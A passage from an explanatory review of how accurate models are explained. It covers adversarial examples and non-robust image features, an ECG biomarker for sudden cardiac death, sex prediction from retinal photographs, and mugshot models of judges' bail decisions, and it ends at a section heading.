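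A model can also be fragile when the data have no faint patterns to exploit. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. Once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, changes about a hundredth as large as those a simple rule could withstand were enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

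His most basic complaint is that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because any data would have such features. For example, one could take the score for pointed ears and invent a new feature that equals it on every natural photograph but has the opposite sign on photographs with a certain faint pattern that never occurs in nature. The new feature is useful and non-robust, but it contains no new information about cats. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but answer that a network that learned only such invented features from the mislabelled photographs would have failed on ordinary ones, which lack the faint pattern. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

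They also said they had never claimed that *all* adversarial examples come from useful features. A faithful explanation can show a model using features that people consider irrelevant as long as some useful features are invisible to people.

### Separating the two kinds of adversarial example

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting points. They measured how much an alteration changed the copies' average output, and divided this by the typical difference in that output between ordinary photographs of the two classes. A score near 0 means the alteration exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug, while a score near 1 means it changes the copies' output about as much as changing the object would.

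The mix depended on the size of the alteration. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, these were the shares of successful attacks that scored below 0.1:

| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 | Share scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

So the faintest successful attacks mostly exploited quirks, while stronger ones nearly always changed features that the copies shared. Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered photographs at random. The network still gave the attacker's answer 95% of the time when the attack used the standard method, but it went back to the correct answer 86% of the time when the alterations were designed to fool only one network.

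A training method that smooths out abrupt changes in a network's behaviour reduced the number of quirks but left the shared features as easy to reverse as before. This suggests that the quirks and the shared features are separate weaknesses, though Crawford and colleagues expect many attacks to involve both.

Their score is limited because the copies had the same design, training data and training method as the original. The copies would therefore also agree on a pattern that networks of this kind respond to but other learning methods do not use.

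### Do other ways of learning find the same features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods for training networks on images without labels. One trains a network to recognise that two altered versions of an image belong together, another to fill in missing patches, and the third to remove added noise. They used each method to train networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, extracted from networks trained with labels. To see how much each network had learned, they trained a simple classifier on top of it.

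They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images, then took the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary training with labels. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, it was 0.67 and 0.13. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

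Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not truly useful and resemble shortcuts tied to one way of training. A hospital's metal token is a different kind of shortcut, because it predicts the label only in certain data. Their standard is demanding, since a feature could be excellent for identifying cats but help little in filling in a missing patch of a photograph, where a faint pattern accounts for very little of what the patch looks like. The finding that these features predict labels in new photographs still stands, but their results weaken the idea that any learner could find the features in the data.

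Non-robust features might also be less separate from visible ones than the experiments suggest. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, instead of unrelated quirks of the dataset. They trained networks on mislabelled photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested them on images built to contain only robust features. If the two kinds were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

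On the nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing is right 11% of the time, networks trained with fixed targets scored 22% to 24% on these images. On CIFAR-10, where guessing is right 10% of the time, they scored only 11% to 14%. Some connection seems likely, because with fixed targets the visible features should have pushed the scores below chance. But Crawford and colleagues found that such "robust" images still contain non-robust features, and the networks may have been responding to those.

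If Springer and colleagues are right, a noisy heatmap over a dog's nose may be less strange than it looks. The network could be using a detail that real dogs' noses have, even though a tiny change to the pixels can disguise that detail.

### What it costs to use only robust features

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.8%. Mouton and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on five collections of small medical images, including tissue samples, eye scans, X-rays and ultrasound. For each collection, they trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one that relied mainly on robust features, and one trained on mislabelled images with random targets.

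They also tested the networks under distribution shift by blurring the test images, adding noise, changing the contrast or compressing the files. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. PathMNIST contains tissue images and OctMNIST contains eye scans.

| Features used | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, shifted | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, shifted |
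|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Mainly robust | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The network that learned from mislabelled PathMNIST images scored 59.2% on ordinary images, where guessing would give 11%, but did only slightly better than guessing on shifted ones. Because its targets were random, some of the 59.2% may have come from faint traces of visible features, as Goh found with CIFAR-10. The comparison in the table does not have this problem. There, discouraging non-robust features lowers accuracy by 12 points on ordinary tissue images and raises it by 21 points on shifted ones.

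The pattern was similar across most of the collections, but not in a set of chest X-rays for pneumonia. There, the network trained on mislabelled images scored 81.6% on ordinary X-rays, close to the robust network's 83.7%, and also did well on shifted ones.

A hospital that always used the same scanner and software might therefore prefer the ordinary network, while one that expected its images to vary might prefer the robust one. Mouton and colleagues caution that they used artificial distortions instead of images from another hospital, and that training on distorted images might have narrowed the gap. Their images were also only 32 pixels wide. Robust networks may not have to be less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate and fragile.

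### Are people really blind to these patterns?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a network had classified adversarial images. One set consisted of 48 strange patterns that a network classified as familiar objects, such as a yellowish blob that it labelled a bagel. When people had to choose between the network's label and a random one from the same set, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. In eight experiments with five sets of images, most participants did better than chance, even with images that looked like television static.

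In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of participants did better than chance when choosing from all 48 labels. But a participant could do so by matching the network on only 2 of the 48 images. On average, people matched it on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them.

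How often people agreed with the network also depended on the other labels they were offered. One image contained a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues gave people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other options, all of which can have a similar shape. Over ten images with such alternatives, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People had apparently used rough clues such as colour to rule out labels, whereas the network chose from a thousand classes with over 99% confidence.

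Most of these images had visible patterns, so they reveal little about the faint alterations in the mislabelled photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda. They suggested that this may be because the eye cannot detect such small differences in brightness, not because of how people recognise objects. Some alterations are too small even to change a pixel on a computer screen.

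Other experiments suggest that subtle alterations can have some effect on people. Zhou and Firestone describe work by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who showed people altered images for 63 milliseconds and got them to make mistakes such as classifying a dog as a cat. To create the images, they had to build models of the human retina into the procedure, so the alterations were better suited to human eyes than the usual kind. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle alterations can influence both people and networks.

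But a pattern can influence people's choices even if they cannot see it. Someone might find one photograph slightly more cat-like than another without being able to say why. To check an explanation that highlights a non-robust feature, a person would need to recognise the feature and judge how it relates to the label, which is much harder than being influenced by it.

### Artefacts that carry information

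Buckner thinks the debate has overlooked the possibility that some non-robust features are artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. Critics tend to regard non-robust features as noise, while defenders regard them as real patterns in the data. The Doppler effect, for example, makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself does not change. A listener who did not know about the effect would draw the wrong conclusion about the horn, but forecasters who understand it use it to measure how fast weather is approaching.

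His closest comparison with neural networks comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it is misleading about how high the signal goes. In a recording of the heart's electrical activity, the overshoot could help a doctor time the heartbeat, but using it to set the voltage of a pacemaker could cause a serious error.

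A non-robust feature could similarly be a by-product of how a network processes images and still predict the label. Li and colleagues' results fit this idea, because the features were much less useful to networks that learned in other ways. But Buckner warns against dismissing a feature merely because people cannot perceive it. Many birds can see real differences in plumage that people cannot, because they have four types of colour receptor and most people have three. Buckner speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may also rely on complex patterns that people cannot grasp.

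To tell artefacts from real patterns, he suggests classifying non-robust features and finding out which network designs and training settings produce each type. Researchers could discard features like the invented version of the ear score, because the ordinary ear score predicts just as well. He also recommends triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers study the same question with several methods and place more trust in an answer that recurs. If very different networks find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artefact. But nobody yet knows which differences between networks matter. Crawford and colleagues varied only the random starting point, and Li and colleagues found that the training method mattered far more than the network's design.

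Buckner accepts that explanations based on invisible features may never give people a feeling of understanding. But he points out that philosophers also judge explanations by their precision, their accuracy and how well they hold up when background conditions change. Explanations based on non-robust features could be precise and accurate. They may not hold up when conditions change, though, since blurring or compressing the medical images made the networks that relied on such features fail.

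## Real signals that experts had missed

Experts sometimes overlook a visible feature that is truly connected with the outcome, rather than linked to it by an accident of data collection. Models have found such overlooked signals in several kinds of medical data, including X-rays of painful knees. An explanation that highlights one can look as odd as one that highlights the caption on the horse pictures, so researchers need other evidence that the signal is real. A 2026 study of heart recordings collected an unusual amount of this evidence.

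### Predicting sudden cardiac death

Sudden cardiac death often begins with an arrhythmia, an abnormal rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping blood. An implanted defibrillator can end the arrhythmia with an electric shock, but doctors have to predict who will need one. They rely mainly on an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Most people who die suddenly never had this measurement, and most of those who did had a result that wasn't low enough to signal danger. Two thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of a low result never deliver a life-saving shock.

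Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor of sudden cardiac death in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, they obtained all 441,614 ECGs from one Swedish region between 2010 and 2016 and linked them to death certificates and health records. They trained a neural network to predict from a ten-second ECG whether the patient would die suddenly of a cardiac cause within a year.

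Before analysing anything, the researchers put a random 40% of the patients in a "lockbox". They used only the other 60% to develop the model and answer the reviewers' questions. After *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper, they retrained the model on that 60% and tested it on the lockbox without further changes. They therefore could not have tuned the model to the final test, even by accident. For patients under 80 without a defibrillator, the model's AUROC was 0.872, compared with 0.697 for a standard cardiovascular risk score.

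The researchers classed the riskiest 2.2% of these ECGs as high-risk. Sudden cardiac death followed within a year of 7.0% of them, compared with about 0.6% of all ECGs and 4.6% of those from patients with a low ultrasound result. Ultrasound had not flagged 86.1% of the high-risk group. One of these unflagged patients, a 75-year-old woman with a normal ultrasound result and clear arteries, died while waiting for a defibrillator. The model would have flagged her ECG from a routine visit four months before she first went to hospital with symptoms.

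The published figures imply that the model's high-risk group included only about a quarter of the ECGs that were followed by sudden death.

### Tests in the United States and Taiwan

Testing on the lockbox could not rule out shortcuts, because its ECGs came from the same region as the training data. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also tested the model, without retraining, on ECGs from a health system in San Diego and a hospital in Taipei. Both stored their ECGs in a different manufacturer's system from the Swedish one.

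The American data did not include causes of death, so the researchers tested whether the model could predict the two arrhythmias that most directly cause sudden death. In Taiwan, research staff had investigated 257 cardiac arrests and judged that an arrhythmia had caused 96 of them. The comparison group was 4,011 randomly chosen patients from the same emergency department. The researchers used each patient's last ECG before the visit and excluded any from the final two days, since these might have recorded an emergency that had already begun. Half the ECGs were more than a year old.

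| Patients | What the model had to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (lockbox) | Sudden cardiac death within a year | 0.872 |
| Sweden (lockbox) | Recorded arrhythmia within a year | 0.717 |
| United States | Recorded arrhythmia within a year | 0.822 |
| Taiwan | Later cardiac arrest caused by an arrhythmia | 0.767 |
| Taiwan | Later cardiac arrest with another cause | 0.582 |

The model predicted arrhythmias better in the United States than in Sweden, where it was trained. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest this is because risk varies more among American patients and because American hospitals have a financial incentive to record arrhythmias, which makes the American labels more complete.

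The last row is a placebo test, which checks that a model *cannot* predict something it should have no way of predicting. Death certificates sometimes wrongly list a heart problem as the cause, so a model trained on them might have learned to recognise anyone likely to die soon. Such a model would also predict cardiac arrests that start with a lung or brain problem. This model predicted those only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.582 (95% confidence interval 0.529 to 0.636).

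### Turning a low-risk heartbeat into a high-risk one

These tests showed that the ECGs contained a real signal, but they didn't show what it looked like. A heatmap would show only the signal's location in the ECG, so Obermeyer and colleagues trained a second network to draw heartbeats.

An ECG records each heartbeat from 12 angles, called leads. The second network learned to compress a heartbeat, as seen in all 12 leads, into 512 numbers and to redraw it from those numbers. The researchers used it as follows:

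1. Convert a real patient's heartbeat into its 512 numbers.
2. Calculate which small change to the numbers would raise the predicted risk fastest.
3. Make that change and redraw the heartbeat.
4. Repeat this up to 2,000 times, or until the predicted risk is higher than that of 90% of heartbeats.

The result is a low-risk heartbeat that gradually turns into a high-risk one. Two real patients' ECGs would differ in many ways unrelated to risk, but this method starts and ends with the same patient. Changing the 512 numbers instead of the ECG itself probably also helps avoid the invisible alterations found in adversarial examples, because the second network has learned to draw realistic heartbeats.

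Cardiologists already knew most of the changes, such as a leftward tilt in the heart's overall electrical direction, which is a sign of heart disease. But one change was new, as far as the researchers know. In a lead called aVL, the main spike of a low-risk heartbeat fell steeply and dipped below the baseline. In the high-risk version, the end of the spike was slurred, sloping down gently without the dip.

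The researchers then measured the slur in real ECGs, which doesn't require a neural network. They took the voltage readings between the top of the spike and its end, and averaged the size of the change from each reading to the next. For example, a steep spike might give the readings 10, 4, −3 and 0, so the changes are 6, 7 and 3, and their average is 5.3. A slurred spike might give 10, 7, 3 and 0, so the changes are 3, 4 and 3, and their average is 3.3. A second measure captures how abruptly the slope changes.

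Low values on these measures predicted worse outcomes in both Sweden and the United States, even after the researchers adjusted for signs that cardiologists already measure, such as heart rate, the timing of each part of the heartbeat and the leftward tilt. The slur was about as informative as the tilt. In Taiwan, the association was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

The evidence for the slur is weaker than the evidence for the model's accuracy. The redrawn heartbeats came from the data used for the first version of the paper, not from the lockbox. The risk model that guided the drawing was also trained on single heartbeats, so the explanation describes a different, though closely related, model from the one that reads ten-second ECGs. In the earlier version's results, which appear in the study's *Peer Review File*, only the first of the two measures in aVL was clearly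 associated with sudden death after adjustment.

### Most of the signal was not in the slur

One reviewer was surprised that a single lead could matter so much and asked how well the other leads did. In response, Obermeyer and colleagues trained 12 more networks, each on one lead. The published paper reports only that these networks had AUROC scores almost as high as the full model's. The figures below are from the earlier version, as given in the *Peer Review File*. In that version, the rate of sudden death across all ECGs was about 0.5%.

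| Information used | AUROC | Sudden death within a year, riskiest 1.8% of ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Any one lead | 0.78 to 0.82 | About 2% to 5% |
| Lead aVL only | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Either slur measure in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% to 1.6% |

Every lead contained most of the information needed to rank patients, and aVL was one of the less useful ones, although the part of the signal that people could easily see was concentrated there. Even the slur measures gave a slightly higher AUROC when the researchers calculated them in lead III (0.61 and 0.63). The researchers told the reviewer that this had challenged their expectations.

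The readable explanation was therefore incomplete. A cardiologist who learned to spot the slur would have a real sign of risk but would predict risk far less accurately than the model. Someone who thought the model relied only on the slur might also assume that a patient without it was safe, although the model could rate that patient as high-risk for another reason. Known signs such as the tilt probably explain part of the gap between 0.58 and 0.84, but nobody has fully explained it. Obermeyer and colleagues say they highlighted the slur to suggest ideas about what happens in the heart, not because it was a good predictor by itself.

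### From a sign of risk to a treatment

They suggest that the slur comes from fibrosis, a build-up of scar-like tissue that does not conduct electricity. Small patches of this tissue scattered through the heart muscle would repeatedly split the passing electrical wave, which could blur the end of the spike. A few patients had already had MRI scans of the heart. Reviewers who did not know the model's predictions found faint, widespread signs of likely fibrosis significantly more often in the riskiest 10% of patients. The cardiologists' notes on these scans had not mentioned fibrosis for any high-risk patient.

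Patients whose doctors ordered a scan may not be typical, and scans can miss this kind of fibrosis. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Obermeyer cautioned that the link was preliminary and that no biopsies had confirmed it.

It is also uncertain whether the high-risk patients would benefit from defibrillators. Those who already had one were 54.4% less likely to die suddenly than Obermeyer and colleagues would have expected from their risk. But doctors had chosen who received a defibrillator, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for patients with low ultrasound results and found a 67.5% reduction. Randomised trials in such patients had found reductions of 50% to 88%, so the method gives a plausible result where the true effect is roughly known.

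Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for preventing cardiac arrest at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center and did not work on the study, told Scientific American that much more research was needed before doctors used such findings to decide who gets a defibrillator. Obermeyer also advised against implanting one just because the model rated an ECG as high-risk. He suggested using the model to choose patients for further tests, which would not require doctors to trust its prediction. The paper calls for a randomised trial and notes that many promising predictors have failed to identify patients who benefit from treatment.

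### Recognising sex from the back of the eye

Researchers have spent longer looking for the features that reveal a patient's sex in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.97, although eye specialists knew of no visible difference. Doctors normally know a patient's sex, so the prediction has no medical use, but its reliable labels make it a convenient case for studying overlooked signals.

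The test patients came from the same two collections as the training patients, so a shortcut was still possible. One half-serious suggestion was that the network had detected traces of mascara. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported a better test. The model was right for 86.5% of photographs from the same collection as its training data and 78.6% of those from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Many of the Moorfields patients had disease affecting the fovea, which provides sharp central vision. In eyes without such disease, the model was right 85.4% of the time, so most of the drop seems to come from the diseased eyes rather than a shortcut in the original collection.

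It was much harder to find out what the networks were using. Poplin and colleagues' heatmaps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the main blood vessels branch out. But the heatmaps came from separate networks that were smaller and less powerful than the ones that scored 0.97. Even if the larger networks used the same region, they could have been relying on its shape, its colour or the layout of the vessels.

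Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time. When they covered small areas of each photograph in turn, hiding the area around the optic disc had a strong effect on the output in 80% of 120 photographs. They then tested several possible explanations:

- **The size and position of the disc and fovea.** They marked both by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the measurements for men and women largely overlapped.
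- **Inactive X chromosomes.** Most women have two X chromosomes, one of which is switched off at random in each cell, and this might leave a pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and would lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.
- **The angles between blood vessels.** After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, they noticed that the angles differed, and measurements confirmed a correlation with sex.

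Another group, starting from known anatomy, also found a sex difference in the blood vessels. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues summarise their findings that women tend to have more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener tint around the disc than men. These measurements distinguished boys from girls much less well than men from women, which fits a biological difference that develops with age.

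The group's statistical model used 42 measurements of this kind and reached an AUROC of about 0.80 in adults over 40, compared with Poplin and colleagues' 0.97. The two figures come from different populations, but the gap suggests that the networks also use features that nobody has identified.

### Teaching people to see the difference

Dieck and colleagues also made an online quiz to find out whether people could learn the task. It explained the vessel angles, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback and then tested people on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%. The best scored about 70%, well below the network. Eye specialists did no better than the other participants.

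Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, which used explanations of a network as a source of ideas to test. A conference summary of the work, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* (2023), reports 14 testable hypotheses about the blood vessels and optic disc. The researchers then trained ophthalmologists to recognise the differences. According to the abstract quoted by Bownds (2023) in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex*, the ophthalmologists did no better before training than chance or than 31 non-experts. After training, their scores improved significantly, by an average of 2.63 standard deviations.

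That is a very large effect, but the ophthalmologists may not have become very accurate. If everyone starts close to 50%, the standard deviation is small, so even a moderate gain equals several standard deviations. Still, the result shows that experts can learn to see at least part of a signal they had overlooked.

Most of the same researchers later trained networks to recognise the sex of people with diabetic eye disease. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), they report that the heatmaps highlighted the macula, the area around the fovea, in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. They suggest that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, but caution that a heatmap cannot show which feature of a region the network used. Their method also relied partly on Guided Backpropagation, which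 had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Comparing how often men and women develop each complication would test the hypothesis better.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than people, learned by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond what chess players already knew. The researchers showed positions illustrating these concepts to four top grandmasters, and all four got better at solving such positions.

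The study tested only four players, and it measured how well they solved selected positions, not whether they won more games. But chess avoids some of the problems that make medical signals hard to verify. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, not from data collected at hospitals with different equipment, so there was no equivalent of a metal token for it to learn. Whether a move is good depends entirely on the rules, which AlphaZero had from the start, so players can check an unfamiliar idea by working out what follows from it. Doctors cannot check a signal this way because they do not have a complete set of rules for how the heart or the eye works.

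### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

Scientists often explain an accurate model to learn how something in the world works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough to show this, however good both are. A model is accurate if its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Both can be true even if the model reaches its answers differently from how the world produces the outcomes.

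The first of three cases is a shortcut that fails on new data, such as the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Testing at other hospitals can reveal it.

In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the outcome in every population that anyone can test. Suppose that X-ray staff everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that used the position would make the same predictions as one that used signs of disease, so ordinary testing could not tell them apart. Researchers would need an image of a sick patient in the position normally used for healthy ones. They might have to create one, or find a hospital that positions everyone the same way, and either approach requires knowledge from outside the model. Dieck and colleagues needed similar knowledge when they used Turner syndrome. Being female and having an inactive X chromosome normally go together, and the researchers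 had to know some genetics to find people in whom they did not.

In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading feature, but it may still work differently from the thing it predicts. Suppose a pile of logs has one log in the top row, two in the next and so on, down to *n* in the bottom row. A model could predict the total perfectly by calculating *n* × (*n* + 1)/2. A faithful explanation would show that the model multiplies two numbers and halves the result, but building the pile involved neither step.

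Researchers could design a model that has to follow the known causes of the outcome, and a faithful explanation would then describe real causes. Oh and Jin accept this, but argue that the researchers would have supplied that knowledge themselves, so they could not claim to have discovered it from the model.

They conclude that explanations of accurate models can suggest hypotheses about how the world works but cannot confirm them. An explanation must fit with other knowledge or be testable even to count as a serious hypothesis. They accept that people can be justified in relying on an accurate model's predictions without knowing the mechanism.

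The argument seems correct, though it is not specific to AI. Any theory that predicts outcomes correctly could still be wrong about what causes them. Oh and Jin also do not settle what counts as good outside evidence, which is the harder question in practice.

### The argument applied to the heart study

The heart study includes several kinds of outside evidence. Its results in three countries make a local shortcut unlikely, but they cannot exclude a misleading feature shared by all three. For example, if staff in every country recorded frail patients sitting partly upright, and this changed the ECG, a model that detected posture could pass every test of accuracy.

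The placebo test is evidence against this. Many patients who later had a cardiac arrest for other reasons were presumably frail too, yet the model could hardly distinguish them from the comparison group. But the researchers could run this test only because staff in Taiwan had investigated the cause of each arrest, information that neither the model nor its explanation provided.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the slur in patients' real ECGs and found that it was associated with sudden death. That association would hold even if the redrawn heartbeats had misrepresented the model, so an explanation can lead to a real discovery without being perfectly faithful.

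However, the association does not show that fibrosis causes both the slur and the deaths. That claim rests on a few scans and a thought experiment about electricity spreading through a simplified sheet of heart cells. In Oh and Jin's terms, it is a serious hypothesis that still needs confirmation. Biopsies could test whether high-risk patients really have more fibrosis. A randomised trial could test whether defibrillators save these patients' lives, which they might do even if the fibrosis hypothesis is wrong.

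## Human bias in labels, standards and the reading of explanations

The cardiologists in the heart study had overlooked a signal, but people can also be biased about which features matter. Labels can contain this bias if they record biased decisions, which a model then learns to imitate. Professional standards can contain it if experts judge a model's features by a measure that suits some patients better than others. People can also be biased when they read an explanation, because they tend to find what they expect.

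### What a mugshot says about a judge

In the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained models to predict these decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges detained 23.3% of defendants. The labels recorded the judges' decisions rather than whether defendants later fled or were arrested again.

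Two models were used to predict the judges' decisions. One used the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and the other was a neural network that received only the pixels of the mugshot. Together they had an AUROC of 0.780, and the mugshot network alone had 0.625. Guessing scores 0.5, so the mugshot network alone achieved about 45% of the combined gain over guessing (0.125 of 0.280). Measured by the share of variation explained, the figure was about 27%.

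Judges detained defendants in the top quarter of mugshot scores 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

Known prejudices explained a small part of the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan paid people to rate the mugshots for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists had already linked to how people react to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had detained, and the guesses were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The ratings and guesses, together with age, sex and race, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network still predicted the judges' decisions almost as strongly after the researchers controlled for all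 of these factors, so it was using something else in the faces.

### Putting the difference into words

A heatmap was no help in finding out what it was. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that estimated age, it highlighted almost the whole face. They therefore altered the faces themselves, much as the heart researchers redrew heartbeats:

1. Train an image generator on mugshots, so that it can produce realistic artificial ones.
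2. Start with an artificial face and change it gradually in the direction that most increases the predicted chance of detention, using only faces that the generator can produce.
3. Show people pairs of faces that differ in this way. Ask which one the network rates as more likely to be detained, and tell them the answer each time.
4. Ask them to describe the difference.
5. Ask other people to rate real mugshots for the feature described, and check whether the ratings are associated with the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.

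They first tried the method on age, where they knew what people ought to see. People picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Altering one face raised its predicted chance of detention from 13% to 41%. Fifty-four people each looked at 50 pairs of faces. At first they did little better than guessing, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. Nearly 40% of them said the faces differed in how well-groomed the person looked.

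To look for another feature, the researchers trained a new network on matched pairs of defendants, one detained and one released, with similar ratings for grooming and skin tone. Grooming could no longer help the network tell them apart, so faces altered using the network should differ in other ways. About 22% of the comments on them described how heavy or full the faces were.

Both features were associated with *lower* rates of detention. The table gives the change for an increase of one standard deviation in each rating.

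| Feature | Predicted chance of detention | Actual rate of detention |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | −1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| Heavy-faced | −2.2 points | −2.8 points |

The evidence is stronger for heavy faces than for grooming. When Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for the other feature, demographics, the psychological ratings and people's guesses, the association with actual detention was still about 2.6 points for heavy faces. For grooming, it fell to about 1.0 and was only marginally significant. The two new features and all the known ones together explained 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what the network uses has not been identified.

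An association does not prove that judges react to these features. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that ratings of the defendants' apparent mental health and social class did not explain the association. They also ran an experiment in which ordinary people played the judge. They altered artificial faces at random and paired them with random charges and criminal records, so that grooming was unrelated to anything else about the case. People were still more likely to detain defendants who looked less well-groomed or had thinner faces. Looking less well-groomed had about the same effect as moving up 4 percentile points in predicted risk of rearrest, and having a thinner face had about the same effect as moving up 6. The participants were not judges and nobody went to jail, so the effects may not be the same size in a courtroom.

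### Could the judges be right?

A defendant's appearance might help predict whether they will be arrested again. Whether it would be ethical to use it is a separate question. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested the predictive value of appearance with a rough calculation, using two hypothetical groups of defendants whose mugshot scores differ by 10 percentage points.

- Judges detain the higher-scoring group about 7.0 points more often.
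- In general, when the predicted risk of rearrest rises by 10 points, judges detain about 6.1 points more defendants. For risk to explain the whole difference of 7.0 points, the two groups' risk would have to differ by 7.0/0.61, or about 11.4 points.
- Among defendants whom judges released, the difference in rearrests was only about 6.1 points.

At the judges' usual rate of 0.61, a 6.1-point difference in risk would account for about 3.7 of the 7.0 points, so risk seems to explain only about half of the effect. Nobody can know how many of the detained defendants would have been arrested again, but risk could explain the whole effect only if its link with the mugshot score were nearly five times as strong among them as among those released. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges were making mistakes.

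A faithful explanation of this network would show that it relies on grooming and face shape. A lawyer could correctly object that neither has anything to do with the legal question. But both help predict the label, so the explanation is evidence against the decisions the network learned from.

More of the usual testing would not have revealed the problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside about 19,000 cases until a journal had accepted their paper, and the main findings held up on them, presumably because the judges had reacted to faces in those cases too. If a county used such a network to advise its judges, the advice would reflect the judges' own habits.

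Choosing a different label can make a large difference. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports a simulation in which predictions of what defendants would do guided decisions about whom to jail. Crime could fall by up to 24.8% without more people in jail, or the jail population could fall by 42.0% without more crime. The paper also used a model of the judges' own decisions to find their errors, and concluded that a key problem was that judges treated noise as signal.

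### A grade for painful knees

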